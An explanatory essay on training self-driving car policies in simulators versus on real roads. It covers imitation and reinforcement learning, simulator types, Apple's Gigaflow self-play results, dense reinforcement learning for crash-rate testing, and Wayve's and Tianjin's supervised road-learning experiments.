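# Training self-driving agents in simulation: the safety argument and its limits

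## How driving agents learn, on the road and in a simulator

A self-driving car's driving policy is the program that turns what the car observes into steering and speed. An agent is a policy acting in a real or simulated world. Companies used to write much of the policy by hand, as rules. More of it now comes from training, and much of that training happens in simulators, which are programs that stand in for the road, the traffic and sometimes the sensors. The usual safety argument for simulators is that a learning agent crashes many times before it drives well, and crashes in a simulator hurt nobody. To judge that argument, we need to know how a policy learns, what a simulator computes, and what the same learning would look like on a real road.

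An unprotected left turn shows most of the difficulties. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car turning left has to cross the oncoming lane, and at an unprotected turn no signal stops the oncoming cars. The driver has to judge their speed and decide whether to take a gap or keep waiting.

### Copying, and trial and error

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving. The recordings pair sensor data with the driver's actions, and training adjusts the policy, a neural network, until its output is close to the driver's. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach back to ALVINN, a small network that learned to predict the steering angle from camera and radar images and then kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads. For the left turn, the training set would contain recordings of many drivers waiting at many junctions,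 and the network would learn to brake and turn where they did.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error instead of copying a driver. Training pushes it towards whatever collects the most reward, a number that the designers attach to good and bad outcomes. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a loop in which, at each time step, the agent observes the state of the world, chooses an action, and receives a reward together with the next state. In Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive*, a fast simulator with public code, a step lasts a tenth of a second. By default, an agent there earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 1 for hitting another vehicle, loses 1 for leaving the road, and loses a tiny amount for jerky changes of speed. A collision or traffic violation that a simulator detects and penalises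 is called an infraction. The programmer decides what counts as one, and PufferDrive's default list has no entry for running a red light.

The sizes of the reward and penalty determine whether a risky turn is worth attempting. Suppose, for simplicity, that a crash ends the attempt and that the agent clears a certain gap six times in ten. With a point for arriving and a point off for crashing, turning scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, which is better than the 0 for never turning. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a harsher scale, with 0.25 for each waypoint along the route and up to 2 points off for a collision at 10 metres per second. On that scale, a turn worth one waypoint is worth attempting only if the agent clears the gap about nine times in ten. A trained agent does better than either calculation suggests because it can also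 wait for a safer gap, but it has to discover this by trial and error, starting with more or less random actions.

Training a driving agent can take a lot of driving. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained one policy by imitation on about 14 hours of driving and another by reinforcement learning on roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. They considered those 12 days little for reinforcement learning. Sisask and colleagues trained two agents on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, each in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

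### Why copying recorded driving is not enough

Plain imitation learning is open loop, meaning that the policy's actions do not change what it sees next. If the recorded driver waits at the line and the policy would have crept half a metre forward, training marks a small error and moves on to the next recorded frame, in which the car is still at the line. On the road, the car would now be half a metre into the junction, and the policy would make its next decision from a slightly different scene. Driving is closed loop because each action affects what the policy sees next. According to the comparison of test methods in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), closed-loop tests reveal compounding errors, while open-loop tests do not.

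The recordings may contain nothing like this half-metre drift. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, as Tampuu and colleagues point out, so a policy that copies them has no examples of how to get back from the edge. A small error puts the car in an unfamiliar state, where the policy is more likely to make a larger error that takes the car into an even less familiar one.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell on how much worse than the expert an imitating policy can do. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. T is squared because the policy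 can expect up to Tε mistakes, and each mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps. The bound is tight in the sense that, for some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

If we measure ε on the states the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

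A ten-second left turn at ten steps a second has T = 100. If ε = 0.01, the bound for copying is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is also the highest cost a 100-step drive can have, so the guarantee rules nothing out. For training on the policy's own states, with u = 1, the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

These are worst cases, not forecasts for any particular car. In a less extreme example, a car has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from its first mistake. On average, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps in failure. The example also shows that the two bounds use different values of ε, because this car errs 1% of the time on the expert's states and 37% of the time on its own. Training on the policy's own states helps only if it lowers the error on those states and u is small. The size of u depends on the mistake. An expert can correct a car that has drifted 20 centimetres wide, but can't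 undo pulling out in front of a truck. For mistakes like that, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues also proposed DAgger, a training method that collects examples from the states the policy itself reaches. The current policy drives, the expert labels each state with the action the expert would have taken, those examples join the training set, and the cycle repeats. One of their test beds was a racing game. On a real street, the first step requires letting a half-trained policy drive. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025), in *RoaD*, call expert interventions in driving "expensive, unsafe, or infeasible". Tampuu and colleagues have similar doubts about another remedy, which adds noise to the driver's steering so that the recordings include corrections. They consider it useful in simulation but perhaps too dangerous on a real road.

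Simulators offer a way around this problem. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues let a policy drive in simulated copies of real streets, guided it towards what the human driver had done there, and trained it further on the resulting drives. Collisions fell by 54% in simulated scenarios that were new to the policy. The method is closed-loop training but uses no reward, so closed-loop training is not always reinforcement learning, although people often confuse the two when arguing about simulators.

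Even if its errors don't compound, a policy that learns by copying recorded driving has few examples of how to respond to danger. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that dangerous events are rare in such recordings.

### Four kinds of simulator

Programs called simulators have little in common except that they respond to the agent's actions, and their omissions matter as much as what they compute.

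**Object-level simulators** track objects without rendering images. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) describes one from the robotaxi company Waymo. It represents the position, heading, speed and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colours of the traffic lights, and a map of the lanes. A collision occurs when two objects' boxes overlap, as seen from above. In log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements without reacting to the agent, so an oncoming car drives straight through an agent that turns left too early. The other cars can also follow their recorded paths under a simple rule that adjusts their speed to whatever is directly ahead. Sisask and colleagues instead use self-play, filling the streets with copies of the policy in training, as the earlier system Gigaflow did.

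Such a simulated world has no sensors. The agent receives the oncoming car's speed as a number, and glare never hides the car. The physics can also be simplified. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, agents took sharp curves at impossible speeds until the researchers limited tyre friction. These simulators are attractive because they are fast. PufferDrive runs 300,000 steps a second, so one second of computing produces more than eight hours of simulated driving.

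CARLA is the standard example of a **game-engine simulator**. It renders camera images of artist-built towns under different weather and light, and it computes vehicle dynamics down to wheel friction and suspension. The policy has to find an oncoming car in the image before it can judge the gap. The simulator also records collisions and how much of the car's footprint lies on the pavement or in a wrong-way lane. When a car hits a pedestrian, CARLA deletes the pedestrian and puts a new one somewhere else a moment later. It leaves out anything nobody modelled. The first release had 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models, and its traffic followed a basic controller that kept to lanes and obeyed the lights. Rendering is also slow, which is why Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped at 12 days of driving.

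**Reconstruction** starts from a recorded drive instead of an artist's model. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the carmaker Li Auto, describes software that represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the car's camera footage. The software puts vehicles and pedestrians in separate layers so that the simulator can move them. Li Auto runs reinforcement learning on its simulation platform every day.

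The result is built from camera recordings, so it looks like the real street only from where the cameras were. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) attributes the loss of quality away from the recorded path mainly to sideways shifts of the viewpoint. An agent that starts its left turn two seconds before the recorded driver did soon sees the junction from places where no camera ever was. Other cars have the same problem, since the recording shows only some of their sides. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a driving policy. They ran the same policy 54 times, in scenes from nine recorded drives, against a car that cut in, approached head-on or stood facing it. The policy avoided a collision in 22.2% of the runs with an ordinary reconstruction of that car, and in 63.0% when a generative model had filled in the missing sides. The other car followed the same instructions each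 time, and only its appearance differed. Both figures come from simulation, so the experiment doesn't show which is closer to how the policy would perform on a real road.

A **world model** is a neural network that generates what the sensors would show next, given the car's motion. An oncoming car appears because the network has learned how such scenes tend to continue, not because someone placed it there. Xu and colleagues name GAIA and DriveDreamer as examples, and list replaying failures and producing rare events among the uses. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* presents the company's Cosmos models as a source of new variations in weather, lighting and unusual situations. Some world models predict a compressed summary of the scene instead of an image; *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* lists these separately, as latent world models. World models have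 no explicit physics. One that produces only video also has no list of objects, so another program has to determine from the images whether two cars touched. Xu and colleagues warn that without careful calibration, generated data drifts away from how real traffic moves.

In practice, developers combine these approaches. NVIDIA, for example, uses a generative model to repair reconstructed images. The company reports that the repaired images look clearly better but usually score worse on measures of image quality and on the tasks that use the images, unless developers first retrain the repair model on images from their own cameras.

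These omissions contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on real roads. Fu and colleagues ask only that performance in the simulator correlate with performance in the world, not that the two be equal. The causes of the gap also vary by simulator. An agent trained in an object-level simulator has never had to detect oncoming cars, while one trained in a reconstruction has, though sometimes from angles at which the cars were rendered as a blur.

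### Three things people call learning on the road

**Trial and error in a real car** is reinforcement learning in which mistakes can cause real harm. The agent would try gaps in oncoming traffic and learn from the ones it misjudged. Sisask and colleagues open their paper by objecting that this needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Based on their figures, a hundred cars driving day and night would need about seven months to gather 57 years of driving, and more than six years to gather 630. A safety driver, who sits in the test vehicle to take over before harm occurs, would have to stay alert throughout.

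**Learning from recorded human driving** is called imitation learning. A person drives the whole time, so the learner cannot cause a crash, and any accidents in the data are the human drivers' own. Xu and colleagues list the data sources: fleets with extra sensors, roadside equipment, ordinary customers' cars, and shadow mode, in which the software works out what it would have done while the human drives. The drawback is the compounding error described above, which arises because the recordings contain few of the states that the policy's own errors will later lead to.

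**Learning from interventions and incidents** happens in a test fleet or in customers' cars. The policy drives on public roads, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. If the policy starts a left turn into a gap that is too small and the driver brakes, the recording captures both the policy's mistake and the driver's correction, which recordings of ordinary human driving lack. Tampuu and colleagues count such overrides as one way of collecting the data that DAgger needs. But the policy controls the car until the person acts, and other road users share the risk if the person acts late. The recording also can't show what the oncoming car would have done if the driver hadn't braked.

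The safety case for simulation depends on which alternative it is compared with. An agent that learns by trial and error in a real car would crash on the road, and training in a simulator avoids those crashes. Learning from recorded human driving doesn't cause such crashes, so that comparison depends on how well the finished policies drive. The comparison with a supervised fleet depends largely on how often the person supervising fails to take over in time.

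## The case for simulation: nobody is hurt while the agent learns

The safety argument for training in a simulator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that learns by trial and error fails many times before it drives well.
2. Some failures on public roads injure or kill people.
3. Failures in a simulator injure nobody.
4. So the failures should happen in a simulator.

The conclusion also depends on the rarely stated assumption that the agent can learn something useful from simulated failures. If simulated crashes taught it nothing about real ones, it would still have to learn by crashing on the road. The simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because an agent that gets rid of most of its mistakes in simulation has fewer left to make in real traffic. Simulated failures are also easy to produce in large numbers, so training can work even if each one teaches the agent much less than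 a real failure would.

### Why a learner has to fail

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) traces the failures to exploration. A learning agent has to try actions that don't look like the best ones available to find out how its environment works, which is dangerous because it doesn't yet understand their consequences. Common methods either pick an action at random now and then or assume that untried actions will turn out well, and neither tries to avoid danger. Under the optimistic method, an agent waiting to turn left may pull out in front of a car 20 metres away because it has never done so before. Methods that stick to one exploratory plan for longer could do even more harm, since a consistently bad plan can be worse than scattered random actions.

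One proposed way to make exploration safer is to do it in simulation. The more an agent explores there instead of in the real world, the less opportunity it has to cause a catastrophe. Some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators can't perfectly capture many complex situations, so simulation probably can't remove the harm from exploring altogether. But the agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world.

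"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also lists ways to explore safely in the real world. If one of these worked well for cars, the case for simulation would be much weaker. Designers can hard-code an escape, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and designers know them all in advance. A car halfway across an oncoming lane has no such escape, because braking may leave it in the path of a truck and accelerating may make it hit a pedestrian on the far side. Designers can also let an agent run freely wherever they could recover from even its worst action, as with a quadcopter high above the ground. For a car, that means an empty test track, where it can't learn to handle oncoming traffic. A person could approve each risky action in advance, but the agent may need to take too many such actions, or take them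 too quickly, for anyone to judge.

Starting from human demonstrations looks more promising. A policy that first learns to copy human drivers drives passably, and designers can limit how far it departs from that baseline. It should fail far less often than an agent that starts with random actions, so the premise that learners fail many times is most convincing for agents that learn from scratch.

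### How developers use the argument

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains its driving policy by reinforcement learning in a "safe and controlled simulated environment". In the outer loop, an automated critic flags poor driving by the driverless fleet, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. It then tests the improved policy in simulation before releasing it. Mistakes on real roads feed into training, but the policy's trial and error happens in simulation.

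In the same post, Waymo also says that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations a car meets when it is fully in charge, and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) repeats the point. A company can think that a simulator is the right place for a policy to make its early mistakes and still expect the policy to have more to learn on the road.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, describes its simulator as a school where its driving system learns on its own. The company says this greatly reduces the test miles it needs on real roads and makes the result safer and cheaper. In China, Momenta's chief executive, Cao Xudong, announced the mass-production debut of the company's R7 "reinforcement learning world ..." at a motor show, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026).

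*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from PlusAI, another developer of self-driving trucks, presents trial and error as a way to make a truck drive more safely than people do. The company has more than 7 million miles of expert human driving to copy, but copying tends to reproduce human driving. This reason for trial and error is separate from preventing injuries during training, but a simulator lets a developer use the method without endangering anyone.

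### Gigaflow

The largest published example is Gigaflow, which a team at Apple built. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train a driving policy without any examples of human driving. Gigaflow is an object-level simulator without camera images. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with 1 to 150 agents in each. The worlds are stretched, skewed and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps. Each agent starts at a random place and has to drive to a random destination, usually through a few waypoints.

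The agent learns through self-play, so a single policy network chooses the actions of every car, cyclist and pedestrian. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains this network alongside a second one, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, PPO makes the policy more likely to choose it in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. If an agent turns left into a short gap and another car hits it, the reward falls well below the critic's estimate, and the policy becomes less likely to take gaps like that one. PPO also caps each update so that the policy doesn't change too much at once.

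The agent learns little from most driving. On a straight, quiet road, the critic's estimate of the outcome is nearly right and the policy hardly changes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard the roughly 80% of recorded steps in which the result was close to the estimate. This more than doubled the speed of training and produced a better policy. The steps they keep, which include the crashes, are those in which an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

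The team draws each agent's rewards at random, because self-play between agents with the same goals would produce very uniform traffic. Every agent earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint, but the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second varies from 1 to 4 points. If we again assume that a crash ends the attempt and ignore the other rewards, an agent with the lowest penalty gains on average by turning left when its chance of clearing the gap is above 50%. An agent with the highest penalty needs a chance above 80%. The penalty for running a red light varies too, and a few agents are willing to drive against the traffic. Each agent knows its own settings but not the others', so it can't count on an oncoming car to slow down. The researchers also make up to 5% of the agents blind to other vehicles from time to time, and make up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

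A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days and costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km.

The agents drove badly for a long time, at least by human standards. At several points during training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. Each simulated step lasts 0.3 seconds, and the computer runs about 4.4 billion steps an hour, so we can convert their step counts into driving experience and computing time.

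| Driving experience | Computing time | Behaviour at the blocked highway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 minutes | Agents leave their lanes and crash |
| 10 years | 14 minutes | They drive forward and avoid collisions, but can't merge across several lanes |
| 48 years | 1.1 hours | They start to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 95 years | 2.3 hours | They sometimes merge from the leftmost lane |
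| 950 years | 23 hours | All of them get through reliably, without incident |

Unprotected left turns took longer. In another test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights. At first the policy could manage only the right turn. It learned the left turns and U-turns later, and the agents did not all succeed reliably until the end of the 9,500 years.

### How many crashes would that be on real roads?

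Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report how many times the agents crashed during training, but human crash rates give a floor. They cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. At that rate, 1.6 billion km would produce about 1,900 crashes. At the rate they cite for San Francisco, one crash per 24,800 km, the total would be about 65,000.

Some of those crashes would be very serious. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder and chief executive, writes in *Simulator realism* (2025) that human drivers have roughly one life-threatening accident per 10 million miles and one death per 100 million. At those rates, 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles) would bring around 100 life-threatening accidents and 10 deaths.

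All of these figures assume that the agent drives as well as an average person from the first kilometre, but it starts out driving worse. Suppose it crashed at a hundred times the US average rate for the first 90 million km, roughly the point at which the agents had mastered the blocked highway. That stretch alone would add nearly 11,000 crashes. The factor of a hundred is invented, and it may well be too low for an agent that begins by driving out of its lane and into other cars.

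Nobody would have run the same training on public roads, though, so Gigaflow can't be credited with preventing these crashes. Even with a thousand cars driving day and night, the training would have taken nine and a half years, and any regulator would have stopped it within days. Without the simulator, developers would probably have trained a different policy by imitation, or none at all. The arithmetic does show that trial and error on this scale is acceptable only in simulation.

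### Three million kilometres between incidents

The finished policy drove more than 3 million km in simulation, or 17.5 years without a break, for each collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues print the human figure of 829,000 km next to this "for reference", but the two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the policy is nearly four times as safe as a human driver.

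All the other road users in the test were copies of the same policy, and the researchers set them all to prioritise safety, with the highest collision penalty used in training. The test left out the aggressive agents, random disturbances to the cars' motion and erratic traffic lights that were present in training. The agents made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, and they perceived every vehicle as 10 cm larger on each side than it was. Vehicles had to be 2 to 5.5 metres long and at least 1.5 metres wide, which excluded large trucks and pedestrians. Human drivers encounter both, including children on foot, as well as people who are drunk.

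The simulated figure is stricter than the human one in one respect, because it includes every contact and every departure from the road, while many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. I doubt this comes close to making up for the other differences between the two figures.

How often the same policy crashes depends heavily on the simulated traffic around it. In Waymax, where the other vehicles follow the recorded paths of human drivers under a simple speed rule, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and attributed most to the simulated traffic swerving into the agent or to scenes that began with two objects already overlapping. They judged five to be avoidable and the agent's fault. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so that is five collisions in 98 hours, or about one every 20 hours, compared with the earlier figure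 of 17.5 years. The 20-hour figure isn't a fair estimate of everyday driving either, because the scenes are short and include merges, unprotected turns and flawed sensor data.

The Gigaflow team worked entirely in simulation and makes no claim about real cars. They write that someone will have to apply techniques for transferring policies to reality before anyone can say how well self-play policies work in the physical world, and that an operational system would need a much closer model of sensing and perception. Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu have since tried to reproduce Gigaflow, also in simulation.

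### Rare dangers on demand

Another safety advantage of simulators is that engineers can choose which dangers the agent meets. On real roads, the worst ones are rare. Urtasun notes that a truck with a human driver covers at most about 100,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 1,000 trucks might encounter one fatal accident in a year. Staging such accidents is "ethically problematic" and often practically impossible.

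In a simulator, an engineer can create a rare, dangerous event on demand. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, and its world model can generate scenes as unusual as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It is harder to choose dangers that are plausible and informative, and to work out what the results mean for ordinary traffic, where such dangers are rare.

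In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan wanted to measure how often a given self-driving car would crash in normal traffic. Simulating normal traffic and counting the crashes takes an enormous number of tests because almost nothing happens in most of them. They instead used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to create danger. The self-driving car was only tested, not trained.

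Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. In one experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the self-driving car and earned 20 points whenever the car crashed and nothing otherwise. Crashes were so rare that the network had almost nothing to learn from, a problem the researchers call the "curse of rarity", and its reward never improved.

Their remedy, dense reinforcement learning, first scores every moment of simulated traffic for criticality, roughly a generous estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so. The training algorithm then deletes the uncritical moments and joins the rest together. For example, if one car cuts in and a second changes lanes 2.8 seconds later, causing a crash, the algorithm links the crash to both lane changes and skips the 28 uneventful steps between them. In the eight-vehicle experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps.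 The network then learned to cause crashes, for instance by having three vehicles box in the self-driving car.

A network that causes as many crashes as it can is no use for measuring how often crashes happen. For that purpose, Feng and colleagues had the traffic follow a model of normal driving, built from recordings. At critical moments, a trained network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle nearby will make a hostile manoeuvre. Each crash then counts for less than one, according to how much more likely the network made the events that led to it. If P(x) is the probability of the whole sequence of events x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the hostile traffic, the weight is

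W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

Suppose normal drivers in a certain position cut in once in 10,000 times, and the network makes them cut in once in ten. If everything else is equally likely in both, each crash involving the cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so a thousand of these crashes count as one. The weighted crash rate then equals, on average, the rate in normal traffic, as long as every sequence of events that could cause a crash in normal traffic can also happen in the hostile traffic.

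On a simulated two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. To estimate its true crash rate to within about 30%, the researchers needed an average of 91,000 tests of 400 metres each (roughly 36,000 km), compared with 190 million tests (76 million km) in normal traffic. This made testing about 2,100 times faster. The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, where normal traffic would have required more than 20 million, over 100,000 times as many.

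These are speed-ups in measuring a crash rate, and they do not show that a car learns to drive a hundred thousand times faster. Feng and colleagues left the use of their near-misses for training to future study. The estimates also depend on the model of normal driving. If that model gives wrong-way drivers zero probability, P(x) is zero for every sequence that includes one, and any crash that a wrong-way driver causes has a weight of zero. The experiments varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

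*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. In *The ultimate driving test for AI*, Urtasun (2025) describes a method in which a real truck drives on a closed track while software inserts virtual vehicles and pedestrians into its sensor data. A virtual drunk driver can then come at the truck head-on without putting anyone at risk.

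OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* uses dangerous scenes for training, a step that Feng and colleagues had left open. It finds rare events in recordings of real driving, reconstructs them as photorealistic scenes that respond to the agent, generates harder variations, and trains an existing policy further on these by reinforcement learning. PlusAI makes its simulated traffic harder in a simpler way. It might, for instance, tell 60% of the vehicles to change lanes at the same moment, and it trains its trucks on the resulting conflicts.

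Training on extra danger can make an agent too timid or prone to brake for no good reason. In a test, the weights correct for the excess of hostile events, but without such a correction in training, the agent learns in a world where other drivers cut in far more often than they really do. PlusAI says it keeps the harder conditions plausible, which should help, although plausible situations can still turn up far too often. The company also uses a separate safety layer to check each path the policy proposes because, as PlusAI puts it, even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own".

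### What the argument proves

The premises support a conclusion about harm during training. An agent can do as much trial and error as a developer wants in a simulator without injuring anyone, while the same amount on public roads would injure many people. Gigaflow's agents drove 1.6 billion km in simulation without hurting anyone, but that would be true however badly the policy drove a real car, so it is no evidence that the policy would drive one well. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers a self-driving car that learns in simulation not to hit pedestrians, and points out that however good the training is, some risk remains that such a system will do something extremely harmful after deployment, which the premises don't address.

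## The case for learning from real roads

A policy trained on real streets has no sim-to-real gap, because its camera images contain real glare and the oncoming drivers are people. It may still do badly in a city where it wasn't trained.

Supporters of road learning can also argue that an agent can learn on real roads without hurting anyone. A safety driver can stop most errors before they cause harm, and each takeover provides an example of a mistake the policy actually makes. An agent that learns from recorded human driving doesn't need to explore. If that is right, a simulator removes a danger that a careful developer has already dealt with, and it adds work because someone has to check that the simulated world resembles the real one.

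### Learning to drive in a day

The best-known demonstration came from the British company Wayve. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) let an untrained neural network drive a real car and learn from its mistakes, which they describe as a first for deep reinforcement learning. The car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, had to stay in lane along 250 metres of private road. The network received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed.

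The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. The episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance covered before the takeover, and nobody had to tell the agent where the lane was.

Like Gigaflow's PPO, the learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), trains a policy network, here called the actor, alongside a critic. This critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the actor from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Training pulls the critic's estimate towards

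r + 0.9 × Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the actor would choose there. If the driver takes over, the second term is zero. At a steady speed, an action that keeps the car going indefinitely is therefore worth 10r, while one that makes the driver grab the wheel at once is worth only r. The actor shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

To explore, the agent adds random noise to the actor's choices. With stronger noise, the agent sees more of what can happen, but the safety driver finds the car harder to anticipate, so the researchers had to tune the noise with the driver's comfort in mind. The algorithm also stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, so it learns a lot from very little driving.

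| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | none | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | none | 11 |
| Learned from the raw camera image | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from a compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 minutes | 0 |

Kendall and colleagues report that one agent learned to follow the lane in less than 200 metres of driving. They give the best result for each policy, so a typical run may have gone less well.

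The set-up kept the danger low. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. At that speed, a car stops in a little over 3 metres if the driver takes a second to react and then brakes hard. When someone else wanted to use the road, the team could stop the episode and erase it from the training. The car's typical mistake was drifting out of the lane, which a driver can see coming and correct.

In city traffic, these protections disappear. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the same driver needs more than 40 metres to stop, and some mistakes leave no time for a correction. The reward would also have to change because it doesn't include a destination, and Kendall and colleagues note that an agent might avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning across traffic. The agent also gave little weight to later consequences. It made about ten decisions a second, so a takeover five seconds after a bad decision is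 weighted at only about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50) in the critic's estimate of that decision. That hardly matters for keeping to a lane, but a left turn can go wrong several seconds after the driver commits to it.

The experiment also used simulation. The team first built a simulator of country roads and used it to choose the algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps between episodes. They call the simulator "essential" for this. Much of the trial and error needed to get reinforcement learning to work had therefore happened before the tests in the car began.

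### Takeovers as lessons

In a more recent experiment, described in *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Their agent receives no reward for speed or distance. When the human supervisor takes over, training assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action the agent would have taken instead. It then spreads these values to the moments when nobody intervened, much as DDPG's critic carries reward back from later steps to earlier ones.

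Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, a little under three hours. For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle drove almost at random and the human often took over. By 40,000 steps, it could drive straight, though its speed still wavered. Takeovers jumped at around 50,000, when the researchers introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000, the vehicle was completing the route on its own. It then drove a second route it hadn't trained on, past a stationary vehicle and through a busy junction.

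Li and colleagues describe the safety cost as low, but they give collision counts only for a separate experiment in a simulator, where people supervised the agent using a gaming steering wheel. The supervised agent had about 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps. The best of the unsupervised reinforcement learning methods had about 7,400 in a million steps, roughly 12 times the rate, and after training it reached its destination 77% of the time, compared with 83% for the supervised agent. When people did all the driving, they had 23 collisions in 50,000 steps, so many of the supervised agent's collisions may reflect a hard course rather than careless supervision. The result supports the idea that a person can stop most errors, at least over a short session with an agent that fails often enough to keep the person busy.

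Trial and error in full-size cars is still rare. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on fast driving with one-tenth-scale cars, says that the large sim-to-real gap for vehicles has led several groups to train directly in the real world. Some of them replace the human safeguard with a program, such as a simple controller that returns the car to its path after it leaves the track.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) tested a full-size truck on a snow-covered track, where it followed and overtook other vehicles. The truck used a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without exploring. The trials are qualitative evidence that the policy can run on real hardware, but they give no crash rate. In *MILER* (2026), two vehicles each drove three laps of a 3 km test track without a takeover, but their policy was trained in a simulator.

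Researchers even study takeovers in simulation. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) replays 500 traffic scenarios from Waymo's recordings, with a separately trained policy in place of the human expert. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) also uses a simulator and a trained program as the expert for its driving experiments. This is inexpensive and puts no one at risk, but a program doesn't get bored or distracted, so these experiments can't test how reliable a human supervisor is.

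### What Tesla and Wayve do now

Tesla makes the largest claim for road data. Its fleet generates 500 years of driving data every day, according to *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving*, EVBase's report on an October 2025 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI. At that rate, the fleet would match the 9,500 simulated years of Gigaflow's training run in 19 days, with data from real streets and real people.

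But most of those frames show little of interest. Tampuu and colleagues point out that driving straight at a steady speed dominates such recordings. A policy trained to maximize average accuracy may copy ordinary driving precisely but get worse at rare, difficult situations, so adding more data can even make it handle new situations less well. Developers can give the rarer examples more weight, but they have to collect them first.

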